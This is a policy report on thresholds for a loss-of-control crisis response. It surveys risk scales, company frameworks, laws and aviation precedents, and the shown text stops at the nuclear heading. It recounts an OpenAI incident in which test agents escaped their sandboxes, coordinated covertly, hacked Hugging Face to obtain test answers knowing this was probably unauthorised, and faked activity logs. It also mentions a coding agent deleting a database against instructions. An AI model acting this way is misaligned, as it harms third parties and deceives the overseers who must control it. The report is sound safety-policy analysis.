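# Misalignment risk thresholds: how much risk should trigger a loss-of-control crisis response

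## What is a misalignment risk threshold, and what would crossing it trigger?

A misalignment risk threshold is the level of estimated risk from an AI system's unwanted goals or behaviour above which an AI developer or a government moves from routine handling to a crisis response. Routine handling includes steps such as retraining a model or delaying its release by a few weeks. A crisis response can mean halting all use of the model, cutting off the data centres it runs on or, in the most extreme case, declaring a national emergency.

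An AI system is misaligned when it acts on goals or dispositions that its developers did not intend and would reject if they understood them. Honest mistakes do not count as misalignment, so a coding model that writes a faulty function has only made an error, but it may be misaligned if it hides the fault so that its work passes review.

Misalignment risk thresholds exist to prevent "loss of control", a state in which people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert assessment, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control can happen either because AI systems actively undermine the measures that hold them in check or because people passively cede control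 to them.

Misalignment and loss of control only partly overlap. Developers can correct a misaligned model that is weak or closely watched, and people can lose control even when no system is working against them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes "adversarial" loss of control, in which a system intentionally undermines human control, from "accidental" loss of control, such as when many AI agents interact too fast for anyone to intervene. A misalignment threshold mainly concerns the adversarial kind, and a policy has to state whether the accidental kind also counts.

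### How much loss of control is a crisis?

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe an event must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers events that already happen. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the example of a coding system that deleted a company's production database after users had told it to change nothing. That event falls well outside the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because nobody had trouble stopping the system. A crisis threshold based on the literal European wording would already have been crossed many times.

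To bring some order to this, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They sorted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way). Three grades came out of the exercise:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, which people can contain easily and cheaply. The wiped database belongs here.
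- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues separate Deviation from Bounded loss of control by economic damage. They took their threshold from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more, about $1.4 billion after inflation. This was the assessment's highest economic threshold; the figure for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the Bounded grade, four in Strict and none in Deviation. The group inferred that researchers do not normally mean small incidents when they write about loss of control.

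The inference seems sound, but the exact boundary matters little. The least costly of the 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion, so a boundary at $5 billion or $20 billion would have sorted them identically. Stix and colleagues describe the boundaries as inexact. They also used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, because the literature rarely gives enough detail to estimate persistence separately. As a result, the chart cannot show harm that is small so far but very hard to stop, which is arguably when an early crisis response would be most valuable.

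*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, proposes a second scale, which grades the evidence in five warning levels above a baseline. The level depends on how often people observe warning indicators, such as deception or resistance to shutdown, and whether they observe them in testing or in production (real use).

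| Level | Name | What observers would see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Consistent patterns across many production incidents; two or more indicators together; growing frequency or sophistication |
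| 4 | Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm at scale |

The lower levels depend on where the evidence was found, and the upper levels depend on damage. This makes the scale easy to apply, but a low level does not necessarily mean low danger. If a single laboratory study found that a model would deceive its overseers whenever it could get away with it, that finding would be rated Level 1, however dangerous the model, until other studies supported it or someone caught the model doing so in real use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and their schema does not assign a particular response to each level.

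### A line in a policy and a point in the world

"Threshold" has two meanings in this literature. It can be a point, set by policy, at which people have agreed to declare a crisis. It can also be the point, in reality or in a model, at which control fails or becomes much harder to keep.

IST's schema contains a threshold of the latter sort, past which nobody can restore the systems to a safe state without destructive measures. *dynamical models of ai governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, contains another. It simulates how cooperative and uncooperative AI labour might grow, based on rates such as how quickly people detect and fix misbehaviour. The modellers check whether the uncooperative share stays below 10%. They chose that figure "somewhat arbitrarily" and do not attach much meaning to the exact level.

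A sensible policy threshold leaves enough time to respond before control is lost. If gathering the evidence takes a month and organising a shutdown takes another two weeks, a policy that triggers at the moment of failure triggers six weeks too late. Stix and colleagues describe an earlier condition, the "state of vulnerability", that is perhaps a better reference point. In this state, AI systems already have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off, whether misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. A policy that triggers only at a visible failure does nothing during this period, when society depends on nothing going wrong.

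However, there may be no sharp point at which control is lost. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when it happened. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting such events. They describe one way this could happen, in which operators check AI agents' output less critically as the agents prove useful, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never intended to give. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats partial loss of control as common in human affairs, as when governments lose elections, and often recoverable. If there is no sharp point, someone has to choose where to draw the line, and "threshold" from here on means that chosen line.

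### Compute, capability and risk

Policies can draw the line on three different quantities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, set out the differences:

- A **compute threshold** refers to the amount of computation that went into training a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can measure this easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect proxy for danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.
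- A **capability threshold** refers to what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Capabilities are closer to risk than compute is, and testers can evaluate them with some confidence.
- A **risk threshold** refers to the likelihood and severity of harm itself. An example would be a rule that the chance of a Bounded loss of control must stay below one in 10,000 per year.

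Capability is an especially incomplete measure of misalignment risk. A capability test shows whether a model could evade its overseers. The risk also depends on whether, how often and under what conditions it would do so, and on the safeguards around it, so two models with identical capabilities can pose very different risks.

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons for using risk thresholds. The main one is that these thresholds refer directly to harm to society, so they do not restrict a model merely for being large or capable. They also allow dangers as different as cyberattacks and rogue AI to be measured in a common unit, such as expected deaths. This helps to allocate safety spending consistently, though Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone could do the same. Third, a threshold ties the risk estimate to a decision, so a company cannot commission an estimate and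 then ignore a worrying result. Fourth, setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Finally, a limit on risk lets developers choose the cheapest or best way to meet it, whereas a rule requiring particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

There are four objections to this, and the most serious is that the risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and companies know their models while governments know more about where society is vulnerable. A second objection is that general-purpose technology has countless consequences, and a developer cannot be responsible for all of them. This objection is weaker for loss of control than for most AI risks. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are especially warranted where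 a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream business could be held accountable instead.

The third objection is that a company that cannot move the threshold has a stronger incentive to push down the risk estimate, which partly cancels one of the advantages. The estimates are so uncertain that the company could do this without lying. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, having regulators verify the estimates, and splitting a scenario into steps that different people estimate. These measures would make manipulation harder but would do little about an error that all the assessors share. The last objection is that setting an acceptable level of risk requires contested value judgements, for instance about future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly each time they release a model.

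They advise companies to let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model's capabilities could lead to harm. It would use that map to identify which capabilities would push the risk over the limit without added safeguards, and would normally act when a model reached one of them. The company could also compare a direct risk estimate with the limit, as one consideration among several.

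This advice dates from June 2024 and reflects how unreliable the authors judged risk estimates to be at the time. They expected risk thresholds to play a larger role if estimates improved. Practice has not moved far in that direction. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of frontier AI still mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are still no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

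### What a complete threshold has to state

A threshold that people can act on needs six parts:

1. **The harm.** Which grade of loss of control counts, from which systems, and through which causes?
2. **The unit and time window.** Is the risk score a probability, an expected loss or a rate of misbehaviour, and does it apply per model, per company or per year?
3. **The cut-off.** At what value does the response change?
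4. **The measurer.** Who produces the score, and who can challenge it?
5. **The action.** What must happen, who orders it, and how soon?
6. **The condition for standing down.** What has to be true before normal operation resumes?

These parts depend on one another. Koessler and colleagues point out that the fewer scenarios a threshold covers, the lower it should be, because each scenario is only a fraction of the total risk. The US space industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. When it merged the three, the joint limit became 100 in a million, close to their sum. A threshold that covers a shorter period should be lower for the same reason.

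A threshold can also count either the total risk or only the risk that AI adds. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to count only the added risk. They treat rogue AI as a new risk, for which the total is the natural quantity. A developer might still be tempted to subtract the risk that its competitors would create anyway, and if every developer did so, each could justify its own recklessness by pointing to the others.

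Suppose a developer adopts this rule: "If our safety team puts the probability that our models cause a Bounded loss of control above 1%, we will suspend all use of them until an outside reviewer confirms that the fault is gone." The rule specifies the harm, the cut-off, who estimates the risk, the action and the condition for resuming, but not the time window. If the safety team estimates a steady risk of 0.3% per year, the risk over one year is below the cut-off and the models stay in use. Over five years, the risk is 1 − 0.997<sup>5</sup>, or about 1.5%, and the company must suspend use. The rule gives no basis for choosing between the two periods, and under commercial pressure the company would probably choose one year.

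Real statements can have similar gaps. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. This is a reasonable call for attention, and they do not offer it as an operating rule. It could not serve as one because it doesn't specify a time window or who is responsible for the estimate.

### From extra monitoring to a national emergency

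The possible actions vary enormously in cost. Combining the options in Koessler and colleagues with the containment measures in Gruetzemacher gives a rough order:

1. Closer monitoring and a further round of in-depth tests, possibly by outside evaluators.
2. Notice to the company's board or to a regulator, who may have the power to veto the next step.
3. A pause in training or release, or isolation of the affected system.
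4. Withdrawal and shutdown of the model by its developer.
5. Government orders that deny the system computing power or divide and shut down networks, in coordination with other countries.
6. A national emergency in which the authorities switch off power or industrial production and accept catastrophic side effects in order to prevent something worse.

Because the range is so wide, a single threshold is unlikely to work for everything. Koessler and colleagues describe using several thresholds, so that a low one triggers minor precautions and a higher one stops the activity altogether. A false alarm, meaning a crisis response to a system that was safe, would waste some staff time if the response was mild, but could kill many people if it was drastic. A miss, meaning no response to a dangerous system, can be even worse. Gruetzemacher also intended the most drastic measures for systems already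 operating outside human control. They would be much harder to justify on an estimate alone, before anything had visibly gone wrong, and governments would need emergency plans of the kind that *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for.

The appropriate response depends on the kind of failure as well as its size. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interruptions prepared in advance and quick to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For a misaligned system, which may adapt to whatever people do against it, he recommends deliberate escalation, with each measure staying in place until someone has verified that it worked.

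The decision to stand down should depend on the estimated risk that would remain after the emergency measures end. A shutdown lowers the current risk simply because the system is off. If the policy allows normal operation to resume once the estimated risk falls below the threshold, the shutdown meets that condition almost at once, even though the original fault remains. Gruetzemacher therefore insists on removing the threat before anyone relaxes containment, and warns that a contained system might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices.

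## Which loss-of-control thresholds do companies and laws use now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy on dangerous AI capabilities, and laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to have one. These policies and laws mostly rely on capability thresholds described in words, and the developer judges whether a model has reached one. None states a probability of losing control above which a developer has to stop. Their numbers concern other things, such as how many deaths count as a catastrophe, how fast AI research is moving or how soon a company has to report an incident.

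### What the companies promise

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company describes a collective action problem in which the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone.

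Anthropic's threshold closest to loss of control applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act autonomously and covertly. A system crosses it when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic is thinking mainly of models used inside AI companies. These models could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic called this threshold "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0 and had renamed it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" by version 3.4, effective from July, without changing the definition.

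Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic commits to describing the model's abilities and tendencies, its own monitoring and the overall level of risk in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It recommends that developers across the industry go further and make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard too but gives no guarantee, partly because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. The policy does not require a halt if Anthropic's published argument turns out to be weak.

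A separate threshold, for AI that automates research, does contain numbers. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 has two alternative tests. The first is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. This speed is compared with both the expected rate and the fastest rate that Anthropic saw over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

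A doubling in this sense means two years of progress in one, which squares the yearly growth factor. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the "effective" scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. With a doubling, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still takes judgement, even with numbers. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold in the previous version of its policy. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

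Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both of which involve models past the research threshold:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors at this level have strong safety measures.** It will delay until its own measures are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

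Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor, although Anthropic has since added that it may still pause whenever it sees fit.

The collective action argument is partly right, since a pause by one company does little to reduce the risk from the others. But the risk is probably also highest when a company is in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic has put some limits on this reasoning. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The earlier promise was also weaker than many people assumed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic,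 points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

The older and stricter of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level without sufficient safeguards. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Self-improvement reaches Critical if, for example, AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

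Misalignment has no threshold of its own in this framework. OpenAI lists the relevant abilities, such as working for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, as "research categories" that it considers not yet ready for formal tracking. These abilities matter mostly when a model is also High or Critical in one of the three tracked areas, because OpenAI must then write a report on its safeguards against misalignment. A deceptive model that was poor at hacking, biology and AI research would not trigger this requirement, so the rule is defensible only if such a model could do little damage.

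The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This resembles Anthropic's reasoning about competitors, but applies only after a competitor has released such a model.

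The second framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does treat loss of control as a category of its own, and in it OpenAI says that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm. This sounds like a true risk threshold. However, the document gives neither an estimated probability nor a maximum acceptable one, and the tiers it sets out describe capabilities:

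- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes complex tasks, but below the level of expert humans, and deceives only in narrow situations where testers prompt it to.
- **Tier 2:** the model is broadly equivalent to an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** the model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

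OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and does not tie any of them to a particular response. Its general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds enough safeguards. As a safety margin, it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

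OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer framework sets a much lower threshold: a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the newer framework lacks the duty to halt at Critical and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. A breach of the newer framework can lead to penalties in California, while the duty to halt, OpenAI's most demanding promise, is voluntary, although the company says that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach.

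Google DeepMind was early to write down thresholds for misalignment specifically. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has two levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to understand its situation and act stealthily in pursuit of a goal. A model reaches the first level when the company cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The response is automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. A model reaches the second level when this monitoring is no longer enough, and the company was still researching how to respond to that. The wording "cannot rule out" means that whoever believes the model is safe has to show it, but it doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

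### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to set thresholds but lets each company choose where to put them. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, including loss of control, a company must define acceptance criteria with measurable tiers. It must base the tiers on capabilities and may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The company must then apply a safety margin for uncertainty, and if the risk is still unacceptable, it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model. OpenAI's newer framework follows this structure closely. A regulator can therefore check whether a company has set thresholds and kept to them, but the code gives no common figure for judging the thresholds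 themselves.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the law's measure of catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures define how bad an outcome has to be, and the law does not say how likely it may be. Developers have to publish how they assess and manage such risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation according to CalMatters (2025). They also have 15 days to tell the state about any "critical safety incident", and only 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer injury. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of incident:

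- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, resulting in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Loss of control on its own is therefore not reportable under the third category. Someone has to be hurt first.

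A bill in the US Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, would go further by requiring developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme, run by the Department of Energy, before deploying them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. The bill identifies the most advanced systems by a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer that deployed one without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill's broad definition of loss-of-control scenarios includes systems that break their operators' rules or resist oversight. Officials would collect data on how likely these scenarios are, but the bill does not set a maximum acceptable likelihood.

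| Rule | What it measures | Where the line is | Is the line a number? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Access, reliance and capability | Sabotage that raises the odds of global catastrophe becomes plausible | No | Anthropic reports on the risk; it recommends a strong safety argument to the industry |
| Anthropic, automated research | Capability and pace of progress | AI replaces all research staff, or progress doubles in speed | Partly | Further security and monitoring; delay only in some competitive situations |
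| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability in three areas | High and Critical | Only for self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High; halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Capability tiers, with estimates of severity and probability | "Acceptable" remaining risk | Only for severity | No deployment without more safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Ability to reason and act stealthily | The company cannot rule out that the model undermines control | No | Automated monitoring, then measures still under research |
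| EU code of practice | Tiers that each company defines | Each company decides | Not in the code | The company withholds, restricts or recalls the model |
| California's SB 53 | Harm and certain incidents | 50 deaths or $1 billion; injury or deception for incident reports | Only for severity | Publication, and a report within 15 days or 24 hours |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Training compute | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Yes, for compute | Federal evaluation before deployment |

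### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how some of these rules work in practice. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The AI agents worked in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open internet access. They got out, used an internal server as a message board, and then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

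An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, played a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. The behaviour was misalignment rather than an honest mistake, because some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. Others recognised the same thing and refused to take part.

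The technical report from OpenAI gives the sequence of events:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on the internal server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that stopping the run is not required |
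| 4–7 July | Agent activity crashes the server; OpenAI finds that agents had gained administrator access, blocks the known routes and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
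| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The delay before detection depends on the starting point. OpenAI's decisive alert came 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the server, 22 days after the alert of 27 June, 11 days after agents regained internet access, and eight days after they first got into Hugging Face's production systems. The two longer delays matter more for a crisis threshold because people at OpenAI already had some of the evidence. On 27 June, staff reviewed a real warning and decided it did not justify stopping a test. OpenAI has since said that the early signs should have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board.

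By then the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, inside OpenAI's own systems. About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

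On Stix and colleagues' scale, this would probably be a Deviation, because the damage was limited and OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them. Under the literal European wording, it was a loss of control, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its models for a time. It took until 29 July to find and shut down one last version of a model from the same family.

Outsiders have been able to check only part of this account. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, but restricted the period they could examine. Fortune (2026) reports that the period was 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local reports 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out May, when the first signs appeared. The reviewers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it handled the incident. The account of the delay therefore relies largely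 on OpenAI's report, though California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

### Which thresholds did the incident cross?

The clearest candidate is OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and build working attacks of all severity levels, using previously unknown flaws, against many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. Several outside experts told Nolan (2026), a technology reporter at Fortune, that the incident seemed to meet this threshold. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said this was open to dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws covered "all severity levels".

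That doubt affects only the first way of reaching the threshold. On the second, OpenAI's own technical report supports the critics. OpenAI concludes in it that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and nobody had given these agents even the general goal of attacking Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents carried out the attack together. Cooperation between copies of a model should probably count, even though the threshold concerns a single model, because under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI is supposed to test a model with the best available tools and settings.

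OpenAI did not answer Nolan directly when she asked whether the models had met the Critical standard. In August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High but could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach. The break-in at another company therefore led to no public finding that a model had met the Critical standard. OpenAI's precautionary finding about Astra came nearly four weeks later and was based on its own evaluations and expert assessments.

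OpenAI and its critics also disagreed about the High threshold, at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model internally on a large scale. In February, critics accused OpenAI of skipping these safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, which that model had not shown it could do. The agents in July worked for days without direction, so OpenAI would find it much harder to use this defence again. OpenAI admits that it was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though it improved those monitors with hindsight.

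The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's newer framework are harder to apply. They depend on whether a model can evade monitoring, and the agents went unnoticed partly because the most relevant monitoring was off. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is some evidence of stealth but does not show that they could *reliably* escape detection, as Tier 2 requires.

The incident did not trigger California's reporting duty. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency services office, told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why this reading is plausible. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth applies only if a model used deceptive techniques against its developer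 to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Each of these conditions is open to argument. New York and Illinois define reportable incidents in the same way.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether these conditions hold until someone has investigated, but a report is meant to prompt that investigation. They want companies to report unexpected behaviour and failures of safety measures even when nobody has been harmed. A spokesperson for the emergency services office defended the current scope, saying that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for minor intrusions but harder to defend for an incident that OpenAI itself called a "warning shot" about loss of control. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI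 later asked California to strengthen the law.

OpenAI still took some drastic steps. It locked away the research model's weights and temporarily stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, citing both the incident and Astra's test results. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

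With Astra, OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. This can be consistent with its duty to halt development, because the duty lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* suitable safeguards. The company can end a halt by writing the standard it has to meet. Not For Private Gain criticises OpenAI for having no such standard ready, since OpenAI had promised in its framework to provide an update before any model became Critical. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework.

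OpenAI also introduced a more concrete rule. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes a pause the default when the evidence is unclear, whereas on 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The trigger is what a model is doing rather than an estimate of what it could do. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

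### Releases that OpenAI's safety committee delayed

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company, can also halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked to delay models, and that at other times its requests for more information or data had delayed a model. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said the committee had met no pushback.

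This is some evidence that a committee's judgement can withstand commercial pressure. But OpenAI has published little about when or why the committee stepped in, so outsiders cannot tell what standard it applied or whether any of the delays concerned misalignment. Delaying a release is also much easier than a crisis response, because no customers lose a service they already use.

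## Can a cut-off be borrowed from aviation, nuclear power or asteroid defence?

Aviation and nuclear regulators have used numerical risk limits for decades, and space agencies have agreed how likely an asteroid impact must be before they alert the world's governments. Each of these numbers depends on what people know about one particular hazard, and much of that knowledge has no equivalent for AI. Aviation and nuclear limits mostly determine whether a design may operate at all, while asteroid-defence limits trigger a response to a specific threat.

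### Aircraft: one in a billion per flight-hour

In US aviation, any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the origin of this figure in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance to manufacturers. British regulators derived it from their work on Concorde, which began in the 1960s:

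1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours.
2. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, so such faults should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
3. Checking all the hazards against this joint limit proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

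Both the 10% and the 100 were rough assumptions. The FAA has kept the resulting figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it says the figure is not a target for the accident rate.

The FAA also does not rely on the one-in-a-billion figure alone. It requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so designers need a backup even for a part that almost never breaks. A manufacturer that meets the figure can still fall short if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a probability, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate one. This exception is probably a better precedent for AI than the one-in-a-billion figure.

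### Nuclear power: two limits and a zone between them

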